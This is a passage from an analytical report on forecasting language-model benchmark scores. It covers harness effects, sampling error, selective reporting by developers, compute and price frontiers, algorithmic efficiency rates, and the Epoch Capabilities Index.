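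OpenAI had argued for the harness features before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize has since decided to report both kinds of result.

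The harness matters even more for the rate of improvement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The available scores allow three comparisons:

| Sol's harness | Astra's harness | Scores | Growth factor | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 7.8% to 62.7% | 8.0 | 3.0 |
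| Standard | Provider Adapter | 7.8% to 99.9% | 12.8 | 9.4 |
| OpenAI's settings | Provider Adapter | 38.3% to 99.9% | 2.6 | 7.4 |

The last comparison is only approximate, because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and Astra's 99.9% from the semi-private ones. Even so, the more generous harness shows slower progress than the Standard one when measured by growth factors, but much faster progress when measured in log-odds. A higher starting score reduces the growth factor, while log-odds magnify small differences near 100%.

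A fixed correction for the harness wouldn't work either. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a Duke University harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, provided that the tester states the settings and the cost. For forecasting, it is better to keep a separate series for each harness. The Standard series is more suitable for measuring a rate, and the Provider Adapter series for predicting when any system will first reach a given score.

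### Sampling error and lucky records

Even under identical conditions, a score is only an estimate, because the benchmark has a limited number of items. If a model solves a share p of n independent items, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80%, the standard error is about 5.7 percentage points with 50 items and 1.8 with 500.

The difference between two scores contains the errors of both. If the record rises from 72% to 80% on a 50-item benchmark, the standard error of that eight-point gain is about 8.5 points, so there may have been no progress. With 500 items, the standard error is about 2.7 points. These figures assume that the two results are independent. When both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is usually more precise, but it requires their individual answers, not just the totals.

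Repeating a test reduces only part of the error in a score. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This reduces the error from randomness in a model's answers, but not the error from which questions the benchmark happens to contain. ARC Prize uses a single run. Its games give partial credit, so the binomial formula gives only an upper limit on the standard error, which is about six points for Opus 5's score of 30.2% on 55 games.

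Records have a further problem, because the highest of many noisy scores usually owes something to luck, as the earlier example of ten equally good models showed. The luck grows with the number of models and shrinks with the number of items. Suppose every model has a true success rate of 80% and the errors are independent:

| Models tested | Average record, 50 items | Average record, 500 items |
|---|---|---|
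| 2 | 83% | 81% |
| 10 | 88% | 83% |
| 20 | 90% | 83% |

If developers test two models in the first year and twenty in the second, the record on the 50-item benchmark rises from 83% to 90% without any progress. The forecaster would calculate a γ of 1.08, or a 1.8-fold growth in the odds. In practice the bias is smaller, because models that answer the same questions tend to be lucky or unlucky together. Changes in the number of models or items distort the rate because they change the bias. A bias that stayed constant on the log-odds scale would cancel out of every difference.

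One remedy is to retest each record-holder on fresh items and use only the second score. Because the items are new, any luck that helped the model set the record doesn't carry over to that score.

### Who ran the test, and what did they leave out?

Anthropic reported that the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, but the model averaged 55%, give or take three points, in Epoch AI's 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different test settings but could not identify the exact cause, because testers often don't publish their prompts. This gap seems to be an exception. Epoch AI later compared developers' GPQA scores with its own runs and found that most agreed closely and that systematic overestimation was rare.

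A change of tester partway through a series can distort the rate even if every score is reported honestly. Kaliaperumal fitted a trend to 14 scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and estimated that the odds of success grew by a factor of about 5.8 a year. He acknowledges that his series mixes developers' own results with independent ones. It runs from 49% in October 2024 to an independent 97% in July 2026, and those two scores alone imply that the odds grew by a factor of 7.5 a year. If the last model would have scored 94% under the earlier test conditions, that three-point difference near the top of the scale would cut the factor by a third, to 4.9.

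Developers also choose which benchmarks to report, which is why Kaliaperumal's comparison of the leading models in July 2026 has gaps. If developers mostly omit poor results, the highest score to date is largely unaffected, because a score below the record wouldn't have changed it. Methods that use all the models are affected more. A percentile frontier comes out too high, and stochastic frontier analysis underestimates how far typical models fall below the frontier.

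A developer can also test many versions privately and publish only the best one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The site turned the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses. The paper found that a small group of developers could test several variants privately and choose which score to publish, and that Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most.

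In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. A 100-point lead on the Arena's scale corresponds to winning about 64% of decisive votes. The paper also reports gains from submitting identical or nearly identical models to the real site, so not all of the benefit comes from finding a better model.

The site's operator, LMArena, disputed the paper and said it is not unfair to a rival when a developer submits more models. For forecasting, fairness matters less than the source of the published score. New votes cast after the developer chooses a variant would gradually remove the luck from its score, but any gain from finding a better variant would remain. Few benchmarks collect new evidence this way. On a fixed set of questions, a lucky score usually stays in the record, and an outsider can't estimate how lucky it was without knowing the number of private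 attempts.

### Training compute and price

A resource-based frontier needs an input for every model. Training compute is often unavailable because developers of the leading closed models (those with private weights) seldom publish it. Outsiders can estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. When those numbers are also unpublished, the estimate may rest on guesses about hardware and training time. Estimates inferred from benchmark scores are unsuitable because the input would then depend partly on the score.

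Errors in compute estimates can change which models are on the frontier. Suppose one model scores 60% with 1 unit of compute and another scores 58% with an estimated 2 units. On that estimate, the second model is behind the frontier, but if it actually used 0.7 units, it may well be on it.

Leaving out every model without a published figure would remove many record-holders, and the remaining frontier would be mainly open-weight models, which anyone can download. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that these trail the leading models by a few months to a year. If the lag is constant, the open models still give the right rate of improvement, but the forecast dates are late by the length of the lag. If the lag is shrinking, the estimated rate is too high.

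Price is easier to observe, but it changes after release. Gundlach and colleagues recovered old prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models and their providers. They multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens it used on the benchmark, and added a new row whenever the price changed. Applying today's prices to old models would include discounts that didn't exist at the time, making past performance look cheaper than it was and progress at a fixed price look slower.

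A retail price also includes the seller's profit. If a developer cuts its margin, the price frontier moves without any technical improvement. Retail prices are therefore suitable for predicting what customers will pay, but misleading as a measure of better methods.

### The main public sources

Epoch AI's hub is probably the best starting point for a forecast of the overall frontier. It separates Epoch's own runs from external results, gives the source of each score, and lets users download the data. Its index of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch's documentation. An earlier version, with data collected up to November 2025, covered around 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Epoch prioritises leading models, and its own tests exclude models it couldn't access, such as Google's PaLM.

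Artificial Analysis is more useful for prices and for comparing effort settings. Kaliaperumal used its scores and costs for 15 combinations of model and reasoning effort within the GPT-5.6 family alone. The main Artificial Analysis score is a composite of tests that change between versions, so each score needs to be recorded with its version number.

Stanford University's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) runs many models on the same tasks with standardised prompts. This makes their scores easier to compare, though a common prompt can suit some models better than others. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard did something similar for open-weight models. It replaced its benchmarks with harder ones in 2024 and stopped taking new models in 2025.

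| Source | Who runs the tests | Best use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Epoch AI and outside testers | Record scores on many benchmarks | Less detail on how outsiders tested |
| Artificial Analysis | Mostly the company itself | Prices and effort settings | Older prices need archived pages |
| HELM | Stanford researchers | Scores from common settings | Not every new leading model |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Hugging Face | History of open-weight models | No closed models, no new results |

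Specialised leaderboards may have better data on a single benchmark, but they may not keep a full history. ARC Prize's policy, for example, allows it to remove old models, which TFDEA needs to calculate a rate of improvement. A dated copy of any leaderboard is therefore worth saving.

Forecasters also need to know whether a low score reflects a technical failure or an inability to solve the task. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* counts unfinished tasks as wrong, so its scores don't distinguish the two. In Epoch AI's tests, Yi-34B-Chat scored only 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing earns 25%, because it often gave its answers in the wrong format. If a series starts with a score like this, part of the apparent improvement in later models comes from following the formatting instructions.

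### How few models set the frontier

Even a large database can contain few usable models once it is limited to one benchmark and then to the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues had prices and scores for 93 models on GPQA Diamond but only 19 on SWE-bench Verified, before selecting those on the frontier. On ARC-AGI-3, only five models held the record on the official harness between March and September 2026, with scores of 0.50%, 1.5%, 7.8%, 30.2% and 62.7%. Four have since lost the record, so TFDEA would have four rates to average, and the date of one release or the conditions of one test could change the forecast considerably.

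Building the frontier in several ways from the same data is a better check than collecting more weak models, which does little to help. In its study of acceleration, Epoch AI used new records only, the main numbered releases of three large developers, the best score available on each day, and a daily series that rises gradually between records. The gradual series prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Epoch reached the same broad conclusions with all four. Daily values add rows to the table but no independent evidence, so a forecaster shouldn't count them as separate observations when calculating uncertainty.

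### A minimum specification

A usable dataset has one row for each test run and at least these fields:

- Model: the developer, the exact version and the date of its public release, with the test date in a separate field.
- Benchmark: its name, version, scoring rule and set of tasks.
- Harness: the version of the software, the prompts, the tools, and how the model keeps or loses earlier information.
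- Effort and budget: the reasoning setting, the limits on tokens, time and attempts, and the amount actually used.
- Result: the score before rounding, the number of items, the number of runs and the standard error, with individual answers where possible.
- Failures: separate labels for wrong answers, unfinished tasks, formatting errors and tests that nobody ran.
- Tester: who ran the test, a link to the original result, and the number of private variants, or "unknown".
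- Resources: for a resource-based frontier, training compute with its source and range of uncertainty, or the price on a stated date with the number of tokens used.
- History: the date when each value entered the dataset, with corrections in new rows so that a backtest can use only what was known at the time.

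## How much score do language models get from their compute or price, and how fast does that improve?

A frontier plotted against training compute or price shows the highest score models reach at each level, and its movement over time shows how fast that score improves.

### Data envelopment analysis of 14 models

Zhou and colleagues' 2022 DEA study covers 14 models. Five are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models: two sizes of BERT, one RoBERTa, and smaller "distilled" versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The other nine are much simpler and feed word counts or ready-made word vectors into a linear classifier. Zhou and colleagues trained each transformer at three learning rates, which set how much the model adjusts at each training step. With the nine simpler models, this gave 24 cases.

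Each case has two inputs: total training time and the logarithm of the number of trainable parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. The outputs are the average score on GLUE, a set of nine English sentence-understanding tasks, and the number of examples the model processes per second. Six of the cases show how the method works:

| Model | GLUE score | Efficiency, constant returns | Efficiency, variable returns |
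|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors with 50 dimensions | 40.8% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Word counts, vocabulary of 1,000 | 59.1% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| RoBERTa, learning rate 0.0001 | 83.0% | 0.501 | 1.000 |
| Distilled RoBERTa, learning rate 0.00001 | 81.5% | 0.499 | 1.000 |
| RoBERTa, learning rate 0.001 | 72.9% | 0.436 | 0.654 |
| Large BERT, learning rate 0.001 | 37.8% | 0.225 | 0.312 |

Only the first two are efficient under constant returns, and only the first four are efficient under variable returns, which suit benchmark scores better. But a model that averages 41% on GLUE counts as fully efficient because it is tiny and fast.

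RoBERTa's efficiency drops from 1 to 0.65 when the learning rate is ten times higher, although its design and size stay the same. The measure therefore reflects the quality of a model's training as well as its design.

Two choices in the set-up make the exact values hard to interpret. DEA works with ratios, and taking the logarithm of an input makes those ratios depend on the unit. Counting parameters in thousands, for example, would subtract the same amount from every model's logged input and change the efficiencies. The transformers were also trained on a computer with a graphics processor and the simple models on one without, so an hour of training time costs more for the transformers.

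The study has no release dates, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement or make a forecast. Nobody appears to have published a TFDEA analysis of language-model scores. The closest work is *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), which applies DEA and the Malmquist index to language-model prices. Of 318 models in March 2026, only two were on the frontier, both from the company Liquid and priced at one cent per million tokens. The mean efficiency was 0.087.

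That mean looks low mainly because the paper assumes constant returns. Under that assumption, a model that costs $1 per million tokens would need a hundred times the quality of a one-cent model to count as efficient.

The Malmquist results are more useful for forecasting. From early 2023 to early 2024, the frontier moved by a factor of 2.9, while models' efficiency relative to it fell by 27%, so productivity rose by a factor of 2.1. Frontier movement outweighed catching up in every period. From early 2023 to late 2025, the cost of equivalent quality fell by 99.3%, or roughly sixfold a year.

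### The best scores at each level of training compute

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* draws a frontier with a single resource, the compute that went into pre-training. Pre-training is the first and most general stage of training, and it produces a base model. Developers then adapt the base model through post-training, for example by training it on instructions and good answers. The frontier shows what score a well-adapted model can reach from a given amount of pre-training compute. The paper estimates it in four steps:

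1. Collect scores on six benchmarks for thousands of open-weight models, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and give each model the pre-training compute of its base model. Hundreds of adapted models can share one value.
2. Convert compute to its base-10 logarithm, z, so that each unit means ten times as much compute.
3. Fit the curve q(z) = y₀ + Lσ(a + βz) at the 98th percentile of scores. Here y₀ is the floor, y₀ + L is the ceiling, a and β set where and how steeply the curve rises, and σ is the logistic function.
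4. Fit the curve to one period's models and check it against those of the next period.

Step 3 uses a lopsided penalty called pinball loss. A model above the curve adds 0.98 times its distance from the curve to the total penalty, and a model below adds 0.02 times its distance. Raising the curve slightly therefore reduces the penalty by 0.98 times the shift for each model above it and increases it by 0.02 times the shift for each model below. These changes balance when 2% of the models lie above the curve, which puts the curve at the 98th percentile.

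The percentile keeps isolated results from setting the frontier. One adaptation of Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B model scored 48% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, while the next best adaptation of the same model scored 8%. The paper doesn't establish why, but notes that several developers usually reproduce an improvement that works broadly.

The S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, never falls as compute rises and has only four parameters. It also allows only one steep stretch, which could be wrong. The paper therefore compares it with a more flexible curve, an I-spline, which joins several rising pieces and can steepen more than once. Two simpler rivals are a single constant for all models and a separate constant for each range of compute. The test is how far the share of models under the curve differs from the intended 98%:

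| Curve | Average error, same period | Average error, next period |
|---|---|---|
| One constant | 4.1 points | 3.6 points |
| A constant for each range | 1.7 points | 2.8 points |
| I-spline | 1.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Sigmoid | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |

The sigmoid and the spline have nearly the same pinball loss in the next period, which is a good reason to prefer the simpler sigmoid. But an error of 2.2 percentage points is large when only 2% of models should lie above the curve. If 4.2% do, about twice as many models beat the frontier as the forecaster intended.

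The check also covers only levels of compute that occur in both periods. It shows that the curve still holds about three months later, but not that it holds for models larger than any in the data. A forecast of record scores usually needs the curve to hold for those larger models. The estimated ceiling matters most there, and models that score far below the ceiling provide little evidence of where it is.

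### Which frontiers stay put?

At 10²⁴ operations, the estimated frontier score is 83% on IFEval (which tests whether models follow instructions), 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA. If these values stayed fixed, a forecaster would only need to predict how much compute developers will use.

On four of the six benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR), which test various mixtures of knowledge and reasoning, the share of next-period models under the curve stayed within two points of the target. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many new models scored above the curve, especially in the earliest comparison. This may be because post-training adds the most on these two benchmarks, and the horizontal axis shows only pre-training compute. Better post-training therefore raises the frontier without increasing the compute shown for any model.

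A second fit estimates the attainable score from the number of parameters and the date. For models with 13 billion parameters, that score rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the start and end of the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro rise is consistent with the stable frontier above, because developers can use more compute on a model of the same size by training it on more text.

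The stability is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the new models were adaptations of old ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B was the base for 167 models in the first period and 197 in the last. Models built on an old base can't reflect later improvements in pre-training. The paper's own tests of about 2,400 further models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, are somewhat better evidence because they include newer families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. In those tests, the old curves still marked the upper limit, with the main exceptions again on MATH Level 5.

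For the leading closed models, the relation between score and training compute is less consistent across benchmarks. Scores on GPQA Diamond rise clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, do not. Predicting the size of the next training run would therefore be of little help in forecasting scores on those two benchmarks.

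The paper tests a way to estimate this kind of frontier without evaluating every model. The procedure picks the models whose results should reduce the curve's uncertainty most relative to their size, while covering all levels of compute. It produced almost the same frontier with about 20% of the full testing budget, and 5% was enough for GPQA and MuSR.

### How fast does a fixed score get cheaper?

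A price frontier answers a more practical question, and it can include the leading closed models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate its movement with the regression

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds(score) + β₂t

Price here is the cost of running the whole benchmark once, and t is time in years. The coefficient β₂ measures how the price changes over time for models with the same score. The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. They cover April 2024 to November 2025:

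| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 times |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The interval for SWE-bench Verified, which is based on 13 observations, is wide enough to include no fall in prices.

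A single rate per benchmark also hides large differences between score ranges. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Segmented rates address this problem in TFDEA. A forecaster who applied the overall 5.3-fold rate to a score that only the best models reach would overestimate how long that score will stay expensive.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate the contribution of better algorithms from open-weight models, whose profit margins should be thin because companies compete to host them. The price of reaching a given score with these models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on the mock AIME. Hardware became about 30% cheaper a year, which accounts for a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Dividing that out leaves a factor of a little over 3, which they attribute to more efficient algorithms.

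This estimate depends heavily on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than hardware alone would explain. Gundlach and colleagues reason that a slower average doesn't mean slower technical progress, because developers often aim for other things, such as speed. That seems right for a frontier forecast, but it means the figure of 3 applies to the most cost-effective models, not the typical one.

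Meanwhile, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. This is compatible with the falling price of a fixed score. If that price falls tenfold while the next record requires a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the last one did.

### What does a fixed budget buy?

The same data can predict the score from the price. For the cost-effective models on GPQA Diamond, the fitted equation is

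log-odds(score) = constant + 0.68t + 0.57 × log₁₀(price)

Gundlach and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm, but the equation matches the price declines above only if the base is 10. The equation can be used directly to forecast scores. If a model can score 60% on a given budget today, the log-odds are 0.41. A year later they are 1.09, so a model can score 75% on the same budget. Spending ten times as much at that point adds another 0.57, which raises the score to 84%.

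On GPQA Diamond, the yearly gain is 1.30 without price in the equation and 0.68 with it, so about half of the apparent progress coincided with higher spending. The corresponding figures are 2.6 and 2.2 for the mock AIME, and 1.1 and 0.89 for SWE-bench Verified, so spending mattered less there. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that scores on those two benchmarks gained more from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward and doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run.

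For the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, however, the yearly gain is 1.00 whether or not the equation includes price. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, especially because records became more expensive over time, which makes the effects of date and price hard to separate.

The two equations also give different estimates of how fast the price of a fixed score falls. In the second, a year's gain of 0.68 offsets a price cut of 0.68/0.57, or 1.19 powers of ten, which is a factor of about 16 a year. The first equation, fitted to the same 53 observations, gives a factor of 5.3. For the mock AIME, the corresponding estimates are about 29 and 12.

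Both calculations are done correctly, but the first equation attributes all the scatter to price and the second attributes it all to the score. The best estimate probably lies between them, which would put "5 to 10 times a year" towards the lower end of what these data support.

### Price per token or price per task?

Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 per year depending on the benchmark and the score. It chose a series of scores, such as GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond. For each one, it fitted a trend to the price per token of successively cheaper models that scored at least as well.

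For that milestone, the price fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, when Microsoft released Phi 4. Those two prices alone imply that the price fell by a factor of about 26 per year, while the trend line through all six models in the series gives a factor of 40 per year.

The figure of 900 appears to come from the series for GPT-4o's score on the same benchmark, which contains four models over seven months. The price fell 62-fold in that time, from $7.50 to $0.12, and a trend line extrapolates this to a 900-fold fall over a full year. A short interval between records inflates rates in TFDEA in a similar way. Phi 4 is also the last model in nine of Epoch AI's 21 series, so its price affects many of the rates. Epoch AI was unsure whether the fastest declines, all from the most recent year, would continue.

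The price per token and the price per task can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a model charges $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens on a task, which therefore costs one cent. Its successor charges $2 per million tokens but reasons at greater length and uses 10,000 tokens on the same task. The price per token has fallen by 80%, but the task now costs two cents, twice as much as before.

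Gundlach and colleagues give this as one of three reasons for their lower estimates. The others are that their data start later and include nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. They don't separate the three effects, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from the unit of price. Price per task is still the better measure for forecasting the cost of a score, because users pay for every token a model needs to reach its answer.

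The rate of price decline still varies between benchmarks when price is measured as the expected cost of one correct answer. Erol and colleagues (2025), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, found that this cost fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, and 3.23-fold a year on the 2024 AIME. Any price forecast probably needs a separate rate for each benchmark.

### Old scores get cheaper faster than new records arrive

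These price declines measure how quickly later models match an old score for less money. Forecasting the next record requires a different rate, which is how much further the best developers get with the same resources. The two rates can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, the first model to reach 70% uses 100 units of training compute. A year later, a small model reaches 70% with 5 units, partly by learning from the large model's answers, so the catch-up rate is a factor of 20 per year. But a developer who spends 100 units in the second year might only reach the score that 300 units would have achieved in the first, which means that efficiency at the frontier has grown by a factor of 3.

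Catching up can be faster because developers can use a strong model to generate training data for a weaker one, and they already know that the score is possible. The frontier rate is also harder to observe, because it depends on how the old methods would have performed with far more compute.

In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Their data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pre-training, so the estimate leaves out most of the recent progress in post-training and reasoning.

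An analysis posted online in December 2025 found far higher catch-up rates for 2023 to 2025. It set a threshold at every fifth point on the Artificial Analysis index and, for each one, fitted a line through the models that successively lowered the training compute needed to reach it. The median rate was a factor of 16 a year and a weighted average was 57, but rates for individual thresholds ranged from about 2 to about 30,000.

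Two Alibaba models make the high rates more believable. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to about a 40-fold reduction in compute a year. However, the newer model costs more to run because it uses many more tokens per answer. This offsets part of the saving in training, but a frontier based on training compute omits it.

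One critic objected that two models with unusually large training runs, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, were driving the result. If the first model to reach a threshold used far more compute than it needed, the next model to reach it looks like a breakthrough. Grok 3 was the first to pass 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later with much lower estimated compute, a difference too large to come from a week's improvement in methods.

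When the analyst repeated the calculation without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic then withdrew the claim that the two models drove the result, but still considered the drop in the average large for so few data points. Estimates at single thresholds are much more sensitive to individual models. At 10 points, only three models define the trend, and leaving one out can give a rate anywhere from about 1.15 to about ten million, depending on which one.

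In practice, the analyst and the critic were closer than these numbers are. For one particular score, the analyst expected the compute needed to fall about 20-fold over the next year, and the critic expected about 13-fold. The analyst's 80% interval for catch-up progress in general ran from 2-fold to 200-fold. Because that range is so wide, the data support a catch-up rate above 3-fold a year much better than they support any particular rate.

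### From a growth rate to a score

To forecast a score, a forecaster multiplies the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency at the frontier. The product is the growth in effective compute, meaning the amount of compute that would have been needed to get the same result with the old methods. If the log-odds rise by b for every tenfold increase in effective compute, then

new log-odds = old log-odds + b × log₁₀(compute growth × efficiency growth)

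Take an invented benchmark with a record of 60% and a slope b of 1.5. The old log-odds are ln(60/40), or 0.41. If compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. The base-10 logarithm of 15 is 1.18, so the log-odds rise by 1.76 to 2.17, which corresponds to a score of about 90%. Other assumptions give other forecasts:

| Compute growth | Efficiency growth | Effective compute growth | Score after one year |
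|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | none | 5 times | 81% |
| 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 90% |
| 5 times | 6 times | 30 times | 93% |
| 5 times | 20 times | 100 times | 97% |
| none | 3 times | 3 times | 75% |

The third row uses a rate close to the sixfold estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Doubling the efficiency growth from 3 to 6 adds only about three points, because the logarithm shrinks the difference and the curve is already flattening. The score reaches 90% about two and a half months earlier. In the fourth row, a forecaster mistakes a catch-up rate of 20 for efficiency growth at the frontier. The predicted score looks only moderately too high, but the predicted share of failures drops from 10% to 3%.

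The slope matters at least as much. With the growth rates in the second row, a slope of 1 instead of 1.5 gives 83%, and a slope of 2 gives 94%. But a forecaster who changes the slope has to change other numbers too, because together they must fit the same past data. If the log-odds of the record rose by 1.76 last year while compute grew fivefold, a slope of 1.5 implies that efficiency grew threefold, and a slope of 1 implies almost twelvefold.

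Both versions predict 90% for next year if compute keeps growing at the same pace. If it stops growing, the first predicts 75% and the second 81%. Past records alone can't show which is right. Estimating the slope separately requires models that one developer trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, and few developers of leading models publish such a series.

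## How fast have the best scores risen, and is the rate steady?

A forecaster can ignore compute and price and track how the best scores change over time. This requires only scores and release dates, but the data must span several years, and most benchmarks saturate sooner. A long series therefore has to combine several benchmarks.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

The Rosetta Stone study by Ho and colleagues combines scores from different benchmarks using the S-shaped formula from the first section, score = σ(α(C − D)). Each model has a single ability C, and each benchmark has its own difficulty D and slope α. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is steep when all the tasks are about equally hard, because a slightly more able model can then solve many more of them.

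Models that have taken two benchmarks link the two. An invented example has three models and two tests:

| Model | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | not tested | 50% |

Suppose both slopes are 1 and test A has a difficulty of 0. The old model's 73% on test A has log-odds of 1 and the middle model's 88% has log-odds of 2, so their abilities are 1 and 2. The middle model's 27% on test B has log-odds of −1, so test B's difficulty is 3, one unit above that model's ability. The new model scores 50% on test B, so its ability is also 3. It is therefore two units ahead of the old model, although the two never took the same test. The formula predicts that the new model would score 95% on test A.

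In real data the slopes are unknown too, so each link needs several models. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations, and left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, because the predictions stay the same if every ability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if they all double and the slopes halve. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

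The links are weakest at the top of the scale. Almost every model scores close to zero on the newest benchmarks, and such scores give little information about how far a benchmark's difficulty exceeds the models' abilities. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

Describing each model with a single number is also a simplification. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. This is a bigger problem for forecasting one benchmark than for estimating the overall rate, which hardly changed when Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random. The S-curve has less support, since a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about equally well.

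### The frontier's rate on that scale

On this scale, the March 2023 release of GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o has 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Among models that set a record on release, ability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Multiplying this rate by the benchmark's slope gives the yearly rise in the log-odds of the record score. With a rate of 0.55 and a slope of 4, the log-odds would rise by 2.2 in a year, which would take a record of 50% to 90%. With a slope of 2, the record would reach only 75%.

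The rate of 0.55 comes from data since 2023. When Ho and colleagues added the few models they had from 2019 to 2022, the estimate fell to 0.42, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.46. The two intervals barely overlap, so the starting date affects the estimate more than either interval reflects.

Ho and colleagues also tested how well a forecaster could have predicted progress using only the records up to October 2024. A straight line through those records slightly underestimated the following year's scores, and the error was larger when pre-2023 data were included. Every model that set a record after this cutoff was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to reason at length before it answers, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose the cutoff as the worst moment for the method, so the small error is somewhat reassuring.

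The same scale gives an estimate of how much of the progress came from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues assume that

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which came in several sizes trained with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

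This sixfold estimate is very uncertain because it depends on k. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. If the sixfold estimate is right, algorithms contributed a little over half of the 0.55 units a year, and a halt in compute growth would roughly halve the frontier's rate.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a public implementation of this method called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in the Rosetta Stone study, so one unit is about 24 ECI points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI re-estimates the index as new scores arrive.

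Epoch AI published the frontier as it stood in the data of 1 September 2026, which don't include GPT-6 Astra. These are some of the records:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
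| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
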